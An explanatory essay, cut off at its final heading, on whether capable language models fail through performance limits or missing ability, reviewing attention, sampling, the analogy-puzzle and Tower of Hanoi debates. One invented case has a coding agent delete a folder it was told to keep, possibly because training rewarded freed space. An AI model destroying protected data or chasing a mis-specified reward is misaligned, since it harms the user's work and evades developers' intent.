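# Transformer performance limits as an explanation for the failures of capable AI models

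## How a transformer produces an answer and three ways it can go wrong

A transformer is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text it is given. The design dates from 2017, and almost every large language model now in use relies on it. The abilities of these models are very uneven. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities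 certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

Models of the same generation still fail some questions that most people find easy. One example in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models have made significant progress on such questions in the last six months but still get some wrong.

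A capable model may fail at a task because something in the way transformers work interferes with an ability it has. This explanation borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system can compute under ideal conditions for a task, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion under whatever constraints apply. A performance limit is a constraint that makes a system fail at something it has the competence to do. The candidates in transformers are tokenization, limited computation per token, weak use of long contexts, distraction by irrelevant text, and random sampling. There are two rival explanations. The model may lack the ability, and its success on tasks that look harder may be a poor guide to whether it has it. Or training may have directed the model's behaviour at the wrong thing.

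### From prompt to answer

Take a short prompt: "How many days is it from 3 March to 20 April?" The answer is 48.

Before the neural network runs, a separate program splits the text into tokens, often whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3, a large model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for public download in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The date question is roughly a dozen tokens long. Tokenization can cause failures because the network receives the numbers, not the letters, so it must have learned each token's spelling indirectly.

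The network then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. In the standard design, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out formally, it adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The resulting sequence of vectors passes through a stack of layers, 93 of them in Kimi K3. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. One run through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The stack has the same depth for hard and easy questions. This fixed depth limits the computation per token, so a single pass cannot finish a calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers provide.

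Attention is the operation by which each position draws weighted information from other positions. From the vector at position *i*, a layer computes three new vectors by multiplying it with matrices learned in training: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It scores every position *j* by how well its key matches the query of position *i*,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *d* is the length of the key vectors. (Without the division, long vectors would produce very large scores, and training would become unstable.) The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the output for position *i* is the weighted sum of the values:

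$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The exponential makes every weight positive and stretches the differences between scores, and the division makes the weights add up to one. Three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a model that generates text, a position can use only itself and earlier positions, so the layer sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

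A layer performs this operation many times in parallel, in units called heads. Kimi K3 has 96 of them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that one head might pick up grammatical structure while another connects pronouns with what they refer to. In the date question, a head at the final position might put most of its weight on "March" and "April", bringing information about both months to the position where the model has to produce the answer.

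Two more of the five limits arise from attention. First, the attention weights add up to one regardless of input length, so in a long context the relevant sentence must share a fixed total with many others. Second, an attention score measures only how well two vectors match, so a distractor (irrelevant material that changes the answer) can score highly and take weight from relevant material.

These formulas no longer describe every layer of a current model. If each position compares itself with every earlier one, the computation grows with the square of the text's length, which *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) calls a prohibitive bottleneck for very long inputs. The DeepSeek-V4 model is still a transformer, but it merges stretches of earlier text into compressed entries, and some of its layers attend only to a selection of those entries. At a length of one million tokens, the larger version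 needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. As DeepLearning.AI explains in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, linear attention updates a memory of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. The other 24 layers attended to the full text in the July version. In K3.1 Pro, released in November, they attend to at most 2,048 positions at a time, selected by a learned component, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. A sentence in a long input can therefore go unused because compression blurs it or the selection leaves it out, as well as because it gets a low softmax weight.

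After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into a probability distribution. The surrounding software then draws a token at random from the distribution. Before applying the softmax, the software divides all the scores by a setting called temperature, and a higher temperature makes the draw more random. Suppose that the right answer, "48", has a score of 3, "47" has a score of 1, "49" has a score of 0, and no other token can be drawn. The software then draws "48" 84% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% of the time at 0.5, and 63% of the time at 2. Always taking the most probable token, known as greedy decoding, removes the randomness. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the forward computation is deterministic and that only the choice of a token involves chance. Sampling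 noise, the last of the five limits, arises at this step because the draw can land on a wrong token even when the distribution favours the right one.

The software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Because every token becomes input for the next pass, a model can write down intermediate results and use them. For the date question, it might first write that 3 March to 31 March is 28 days, then that 20 April is another 20 days on, and then give the sum. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. It loosens the limit on computation per token because the model can spread a calculation too long for one pass over many. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

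All of this text has to fit into the context window, which is the most text the model can take into account at once. Kimi K3's window holds 1,048,576 tokens.

Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, the code that wraps around the model and controls how it runs. The harness assembles the prompt, carries out the tool calls the model writes (such as a command to list the files in a folder), adds the results to the context and starts the next round. The model retains nothing of the task between rounds, so the agent can work only from the text the harness supplies. Long jobs produce more text than the context window holds, or more than the operator wants to pay for, so many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older parts of the history with a summary. Anything the summary omits is missing from every later forward pass unless the agent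 retrieves it from somewhere else.

### One deleted folder, three causes

In an invented case, a researcher asks a coding agent to free up space on a full disk but tells it to keep a folder named "survey-data". The agent works for two hours, removing old downloads and temporary files. Then it runs a clean-up command that deletes the folder. The researcher has only a log, with the instruction at the top and the command at the bottom.

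After two hours, the harness may have compacted the long history into a summary that included the task of freeing space but left out the instruction to keep the folder. Or the instruction may still have been in the context window, but among thousands of lines of file listings it got too little weight to affect the choice of command. In either case, the agent would have kept the folder if the instruction had been directly above the command. This kind of failure is a slip, meaning a single failure caused by a performance limit.

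A second possibility is that the agent misjudged the command. Suppose it ran "git clean -fdx", which deletes every file in a project that the version-control program Git does not track, including files that Git normally ignores. The researcher had never put the survey data under version control, so the command deleted it. In its chain of thought, the agent notes that the data folder must stay, then describes the command as removing leftovers from old builds. The agent still had the instruction but was wrong about what the command does. If someone asked it about the command in a fresh session, with unlimited room to reason, it would make the same mistake. This is ignorance, a failure that occurs because the system lacks the knowledge or procedure that the task needs.

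The fault may instead lie in what training rewarded. Suppose the developers trained the agent on thousands of clean-up exercises, and an automatic grader scored each one by how much space the agent freed, without checking whether protected folders survived. This training strengthens whatever behaviour clears the most space. The agent then deletes the folder even though the instruction is in its context and it correctly predicts what the command will do, because clearing space scored well in training. Such an agent has a wrong goal, meaning that its behaviour is directed at something its developers or users did not want. The term does not imply malice or any experience of wanting.

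Real failures will not always fit into just one of these categories. For example, a developer might reward short answers in training, which teaches a model to skip the chain of thought and then make errors because of the limit on computation per token. Each error is a slip, but it originates in the reward. It can also be hard to tell a slip from ignorance, because the distinction depends on what counts as ideal conditions. If the agent describes "git clean" correctly only after a hint that the command is dangerous, it is unclear whether it had the knowledge all along or got part of it from the hint.

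The distinction still matters in practice because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. If the agent slipped, the researcher doesn't need to retrain the model, only to improve the harness so that it exempts the user's instructions from compaction or repeats them before any command that deletes files. If the agent didn't know what the command does, it needs to learn this from further training or from documentation in its context. Even before it learned this, a rule requiring it to list what a command would delete before running it would have saved the folder. If the agent had the wrong goal, neither remedy would correct it, and the developers would have to change what training rewards. A reminder could even do harm by hiding the problem, because the agent might spare the one folder named in the reminder and go on deleting others that nobody thought to mention.

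The three kinds of failure should also change differently as models become more capable. Ignorance should shrink, almost by definition, though it may persist for obscure or new tools. Slips are harder to predict. They should become rarer if developers loosen the constraint that causes them, but a model can gain knowledge and skill while that constraint stays the same. People also give more capable models longer jobs, in which there are more chances to lose track of an instruction. Greater capability does not correct a wrong goal and may make the results worse, since a more capable agent can find more ways to raise the score, including ways its developers would not notice.

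## The view that many failures are slips by a model that has the ability

Calling a failure a slip assumes that a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. Linguists have long assumed this about people. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that language in concrete situations. Its theory describes an ideal speaker-listener, who knows the language perfectly and has no memory limits, distractions or lapses of attention. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so a linguist who took every utterance as evidence of the rules would get the rules wrong. Chomsky also warned that a grammar should describe what speakers know, because their own reports of that knowledge may be mistaken.

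The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should separate performance from competence in machines as carefully as psychologists do in infants and animals. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" does know the past tense of "swim", whereas one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. To tell such cases apart, psychologists who study infants and animals change the test so that the suspected obstacle no longer matters. For example, babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that the toys will fall. They may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may only have poor control of their hands. When psychologists tried a test that required only looking, infants stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, so they did have some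 grasp that objects need support.

The same method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't start speaking English, but perhaps their vocal tracts are wrong for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone gives a machine example with the same outcome, in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All of them scored at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people need six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone could find no peripheral obstacle that explained the failure, since the images were simple, there were only two possible answers, and ducklings can do similar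 tasks. He concluded that these networks probably lacked the ability, although a more accommodating test might still reveal it.

### What can hide an ability in a language model

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They avoid defining competence as knowledge, because a critic could object that only humans have knowledge in the relevant sense. Instead, they define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. An earlier version of the paper said "under ideal conditions", but a footnote in the published version explains that conditions could be ideal because the system gets lucky, for example if the right answers happen to be very common tokens. Conditions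 are fair when the mechanisms behind the competence can run without interference from auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure that don't belong to the competence under test.

A student can do well on a test without competence by cheating, or do badly despite knowing the material because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models often overlook the second possibility and treat a failure as a sign that the ability is missing. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a model fail at something it has the ability to do.

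The first is an auxiliary task demand, meaning an extra task that the test imposes on top of the one it is supposed to measure. Their main example comes from Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, who compared two ways of finding out whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. One way is to ask. The prompt shows both sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and requests a 1 or a 2. The other way skips the question and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each sentence. For a sentence *s* made up of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, this is

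$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

and the model passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher value. Asking requires the model to interpret a question about grammar and connect its answer to a numeral, and a model might be sensitive to grammar without managing either. This resembles Chomsky's gap between what speakers know and what they report.

Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). None had received any training beyond predicting text. The direct measurement generally gave better results than asking, both for grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage. To compare models of different sizes, Hu and Frank computed a "demand gap", which for grammar was the difference in log odds between the two accuracies:

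$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_{\text{direct}}}{1-p_{\text{direct}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{asked}}}{1-p_{\text{asked}}}$$

A model that scored 90% by direct measurement and 60% when asked would have a gap of about 1.8, and one that scored 95% and 90% would have a gap of about 0.75. The gap tended to shrink as models grew. Hu and Frank found a similar pattern when they compared choosing between fixed answers with producing an answer freely, on number-pattern puzzles and on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The relationship between gap and model size was statistically significant in all four domains except the trick questions. For grammar it was only just significant (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families showed hardly any trend. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, on word prediction and the number puzzles, and the less demanding methods revealed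 the abilities earlier.

These models are now several generations old, so the study is stronger evidence that a task's demands can hide abilities than that this particular demand still does. If the gap shrinks as models improve, trouble interpreting a question should explain very few of the failures of a model that can prove theorems. Attributing those failures to slips requires a constraint that persists as models improve, or one that grows with the length and difficulty of the work.

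The other study that Millière and Rathkopf use to illustrate task demands concerns nested grammar. In "The keys that the man near the windows holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although a singular noun and another plural noun come in between. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were better than language models at this kind of agreement. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received no introduction to the task. Lampinen reran the comparison in a 2024 paper, adding a few examples to the models' prompts to make up for the orientation the people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had been tested on. This undermines the original comparison, whether the examples taught the models some grammar or only made the task clear.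 It is weaker evidence that the models already had the ability, since they might have learned something from the examples. But a handful of sentences seems very little to learn English agreement from, so orientation is the more plausible explanation.

The second factor is a test-time computational bottleneck, meaning that the model has too little computation for the main task itself. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has to answer at once to a person doing a sum in their head, and a model that may write a chain of thought to a person doing it on paper. They cite a 2025 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which the same model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when it could write more tokens before answering.

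A chain of thought adds both computation and text. To separate the two, Millière and Rathkopf used an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it produces any text. They gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps and has to get larger jars because something is too big. After a few rounds of refinement, the model assigned a higher probability to "jars" as the thing that was too big. After more rounds, it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. Its weights and the question stayed the same throughout, so it hadn't learned the answer from further training. This is one benchmark example, chosen as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often extra computation helps. However, Geiping and colleagues found that extra rounds improved their model's scores on reasoning benchmarks overall.

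The third factor is mechanistic interference, in which a model has learned a mechanism that solves the problem, but another process inside the model interferes with it. The best evidence comes from small transformers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic used on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2). Such a network first memorises the sums in its training data and later forms a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a general method. Nanda and colleagues found that the memorised answers could still worsen the network's results on new sums after the circuit had formed, until further training removed them. Zhong and colleagues found that fully trained networks may contain several circuits for the same task. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a cruder circuit could then worsen the results of a better one, but this is far from showing that such interference occurs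 when a large model gives a wrong answer.

### The constraint-removal test

None of this shows that any particular failure is a slip. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine when a failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability. Critics of language models often argue that a model with a general capacity should succeed at every task for which that capacity is enough. When it fails at one, they conclude that something else, such as memorised answers, probably explains its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be a good argument, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the capacity. They point out that people commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, yet psychologists don't conclude from this that people can't reason about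 probability.

Their condition guards against concluding too quickly that a model lacks an ability, but it doesn't show that the model has it. If a slip and a missing ability explain a failure equally well, an observer needs an experiment to choose between them.

The obvious test is to lift the suspected constraint, change nothing else, and see whether the failure goes away. Suppose a model has to answer at once when asked how many days it is from 3 March to 20 April, and it says 47. The experimenter asks again and lets it write out its working. If it now reliably reaches 48, the lack of room for working was a cause of the error, and the model can do the calculation when it has room. If it still says 47, lack of room wasn't the whole cause. The model may lack the procedure, or another constraint may be at work. As in the reasoning about Nim, the case for missing competence gets stronger as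 the experimenter lifts more constraints without effect.

The condition "change nothing else" is hard to meet. Hu and Frank distinguish the demands of a task from its difficulty. Turning a sum into a word problem adds a demand, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Replacing the date question with one about 3 March to 5 March makes the task easier, so success on the new question isn't evidence that the model had the ability to answer the old one. Failures can also disappear by chance: if sampling noise makes a model fail a question half the time, half of its recorded failures will disappear on a second try with no change at all. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the failed questions with the constraint still in place and compare the results with those from the questions without it.

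The relief must also not supply the answer or the missing skill. Letting the model write out its working is acceptable, because the model produces every line. Telling it that March has 31 days is not, since it may have lacked that fact. Giving it a date calculator would be worse, because the calculator does the whole task. Tools are often hard to classify. In a dispute about analogies between strings of letters, for example, the two sides disagree partly over whether a model that needs a program to count letters was ever failing at analogy. In the case of the deleted folder, it would be fair to repeat the user's instruction just above the clean-up command, since the agent had already received that instruction, but not to explain what "git clean -fdx" does.

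Retraining fails this requirement as well, which counts against one of Firestone's own examples. Many image-recognition networks classify by texture, so they label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the object, and these networks classified by shape. Firestone infers that the networks could have used shape all along and hadn't needed to. But the new training may have given them the ability, so the result shows only that networks of this design can learn to classify by shape.

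Removal experiments can also suggest that a failure was not a slip. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested AI agents that needed information from one another to complete their tasks and lost nothing by sharing it. A low group score could mean that the agents were poor at asking for information or that they weren't passing it on, so the experimenters automated one side of the exchange at a time. With all the requests automated, groups of agents running on OpenAI's o3 still completed fewer than 20% of the tasks that perfect play would have achieved, so bad requests were not the only problem. Other models did pass information on, and lost more of their score through how they asked for it or submitted their work.

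If a model succeeds in such a test once the performance limit is eased, this shows only that it can do tasks like the ones tested, under the conditions tested. Success doesn't rule out that the model has a wrong goal, because a reminder can hide one.

### Whether any failure could be excused

The main objection to this approach is that, with enough idealisation, it may count every failure as a slip, and the term would then explain nothing. In people, psychologists can separate memory and attention from knowledge of grammar. They can measure how many digits someone can hold in mind, which involves no grammar, and use the result to predict which sentences that person will find difficult. In a transformer, it is much less clear which parts are the competence and which are the constraint. The attention heads that connect a verb with its subject are part of whatever grammatical ability the model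 has, but they also produce errors when they give too much weight to another noun. A defender of the model could therefore always say that it would have succeeded if its attention had landed in the right place.

Hu and Frank partly concede this, calling their own notion of a task demand informal. They write that researchers studying children can appeal to memory, attention and inhibition, and to what is known about how these develop, but that it is unclear what the corresponding challenges are for a language model.

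Millière and Rathkopf answer that idealisation is normal in science. Any explanation of a mechanism picks out a few of the many causes of a behaviour and assumes that the others will stay stable or matter little. An auxiliary factor is one of those other causes for which the assumption fails. To keep the idealisation within bounds, they count a failure against the competence if its cause lies in the parts and operations that explain the model's successes, and treat it as auxiliary if the cause lies elsewhere. They apply similar reasoning to the objection that a competence which other processes can disrupt is merely fragile. In the modular addition networks, researchers can isolate the general circuit from the process that interferes with it, so they have evidence for the circuit beyond the model's answers.

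The criterion gives the idealisation a stopping point. Changing "ideal" conditions to "fair" ones would not have been enough, because the paper defines fair conditions by the absence of auxiliary factors, which still have to be identified in some independent way. But the criterion also gives results that defenders of the slip explanation may not like. If an attention head that normally finds the subject of a sentence picks the wrong noun, the failure originates in a part that explains the model's successes. By this criterion, the error would count against the model's competence, even if deleting the distracting noun made it disappear. Under the constraint-removal test, the same error would be a slip. The two standards agree more easily when the constraint lies outside the network's weights, as with random token sampling or a limit on output length, because an experimenter can change these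 without changing the network.

Applying the criterion also requires knowing which parts of a model explain its successes. Millière and Rathkopf look to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, which could in principle show whether a model lacks a competent circuit or has one that something else suppresses. Their clearest cases are small networks trained on a single kind of sum, and researchers would have to repeat the analysis on much larger models with many overlapping abilities. Millière and Rathkopf also acknowledge that researchers can sometimes decode a feature or circuit that contributes little to what the network does. Evidence from linear probes (simple predictors that read a quantity from a model's internal activations) has the same problem. So to support the claim that a model had an ability and slipped, an experimenter would need to show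 that the circuit produces the right answers when the model succeeds and that something outside the circuit caused the failure.

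## The view that the failures show missing ability

Researchers cannot yet trace the circuits behind most of what a large model does, so the argument over its abilities rests mainly on its answers. People who doubt the slip explanation draw a comparison with long addition. Someone who has learned it can add any two numbers, because the procedure is the same whichever digits fill the columns. Someone who adds familiar numbers correctly but gets unfamiliar ones of the same length wrong probably never learned the procedure and is relying on remembered sums and rules of thumb. By the same reasoning, a model that fails when only surface details change, such as the names and numbers in a school maths problem, lacks the general method, however well it does on problems that resemble its training data.

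Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this view in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*. They hold that transformers often rely on similarity to training examples instead of learning step-by-step algorithms. Their reason is that training tends to produce smooth functions, which give similar outputs for similar inputs, whereas exact rules have sharp jumps. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but adding one to the second number changes every digit of the answer. A network that interpolates between sums it has seen will be right in most places and badly wrong near the jumps. McCoy and colleagues likewise predicted some failures from the fact that models learn by predicting the next word.

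Some of the evidence for this view is out of date. Yuan and colleagues cite a top score of 29.2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as a sign of how difficult such reasoning is for transformers. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier. But the argument from surface changes doesn't depend on low scores, since a model can score highly on familiar problems and still lack the general method.

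Doubters also object that defenders can excuse any failure as a slip. If no result could count against the claim that a model has an ability, the claim doesn't help predict what the model will do next. Defenders therefore have to say in advance which constraint causes the failure, then remove it and see whether the model succeeds.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave problems of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and the psychologists concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

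The ordinary alphabet appears all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have been relying on familiar sequences. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), reasoned that if the ability is general, performance should be similar with any alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically. They rearranged between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the new order in the prompt. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 got 49% and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols. On the hardest problems, people and models did badly with every alphabet.

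Misreading the new alphabets does not by itself explain the models' failures. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came after a given one, it was always right, and it named the preceding letter correctly 97% of the time even when letters had moved.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an early version of this work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, arguing that the obstacle was counting. They said that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list to see how two letters in a shuffled alphabet are related, and that language models count badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the letters' positions, and it then did about as well as people. It did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it probably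 hadn't memorised the answers. On one type of problem it got nine out of ten wrong, and it had used code to find the gap between the letters only in the one it got right.

This apparently successful constraint-removal test changed more than GPT-4's access to code. In the runs without code, the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer. In the runs with code, it could also write out its reasoning, and usually did. Webb and colleagues didn't test written reasoning without code, so the improvement may have come from the code, the written reasoning, or both.

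Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation for a different reason. They argue that to see that one letter follows another in a shuffled alphabet, a solver only has to understand what "next" means in the new order, without knowing that "b" is the sixth letter. They also point out that code helped less with repairing or sorting a sequence, where converting letters to numbers is less useful. Millière and Rathkopf, who side with Webb and colleagues here, answer that people must also keep track of how many steps to take through the alphabet, but can glance back at it.

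Lewis and Mitchell have the stronger argument on one point. Code that converts the letters to positions turns an unfamiliar sequence into something like "5 6 7 8", which is as familiar as the ordinary alphabet. This removes the need to count, but it also removes the unfamiliarity that the test was meant to introduce. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could find and apply the rule once it had the positions, but not that it could reason directly about an order it had never seen.

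Counting also doesn't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of digits with one cell blank, which the solver fills by working out the pattern. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions. A defender of the performance-limits explanation could suggest that a blank at the end lets the model continue the text, whereas a blank elsewhere makes it go back for the missing item, with no room for intermediate steps because the prompt asked for the answer alone. That may be right, but until someone tests it, it is the kind of after-the-fact excuse that the doubters complain about.

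### The Illusion of Thinking

A larger dispute began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

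The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the size grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones and left most of their 64,000-token allowance unused.

Two findings seem to support the view that the models lack the ability to solve the puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web, so the model may have done better on the puzzle it had seen more often. When they put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks.

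Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, yet the models had scored zero for failing to solve such cases. Lawsen argued that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, which exceeds the models' output limit. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote it with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials.

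The point about River Crossing is correct, and in a revised version of their paper Shojaee and colleagues kept only the cases with fewer than six pairs. But the models had mostly failed by three pairs anyway. The argument from length is weaker. The final list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen attributes this to models cutting long answers short, and one model did write that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks usually came around move 40 or 50, so the models were making errors, not just stopping early. The short program is also inconclusive, because it removes the length but leaves the computer to carry out the moves. A recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise that a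 model could have memorised.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) shortened the answers to Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer wasn't the whole cause. However, the change also added a task, because the model had to work out from the position of the disks how far into the solution it was. On River Crossing, the model did better on some long puzzles than on short ones. With a four-seat boat, where the same pattern of moves keeps repeating, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where it had to search for one of the very few sequences of moves that work.

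### Errors that build up

A model could also know the procedure, follow it at every step, and fail because of small errors. If each move is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is

$$P = p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With *p* = 0.999, the chance of getting every move right is 97% for five disks, 77% for eight, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. Accuracy collapses even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

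This simple version doesn't fit the results. If the first error with eight disks comes around move 40 or 50, a model with the same error rate on five disks would fail about half the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever did. The errors must become more frequent in larger puzzles. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a reason. In their account, attention gives slightly wrong weights to the many similar tokens in a long, repetitive task, these inaccuracies add up over the context, and the model produces a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. For a task of length *c*, they derive the accuracy

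$$a(c) = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

where *r* is a noise rate, *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete form. When *q* is 2, this reduces to

$$a(c) = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With a noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The model seems to master the task and then lose the ability as length increases, although its method stays the same.

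Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the model a rule for choosing which disk to move by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, following the predicted curve. The fit is only moderate evidence for their mechanism, since the formula has two adjustable parameters and other causes could produce a similar curve.

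The formula failed completely in only one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, and when they made it follow a single method, the formula worked. If the ignorance view is right, we would expect models to use such a mix of methods.

Giving a model the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, which counts against the simplest form of the ignorance view, that the model failed because it didn't know the procedure. (For the checkers puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues supplied only a search method that tries every possible move, so the model still had most of the work to do.) Random sampling wasn't the main cause either, because DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse on eight disks at a temperature of zero. The models still carried out long procedures unreliably, and whether that counts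 as a slip depends on how competence is defined. The failures were probably slips if competence means knowing how to solve the puzzle, but if it includes executing hundreds of steps without a mistake, the models lacked it.

### The puzzles in 2026

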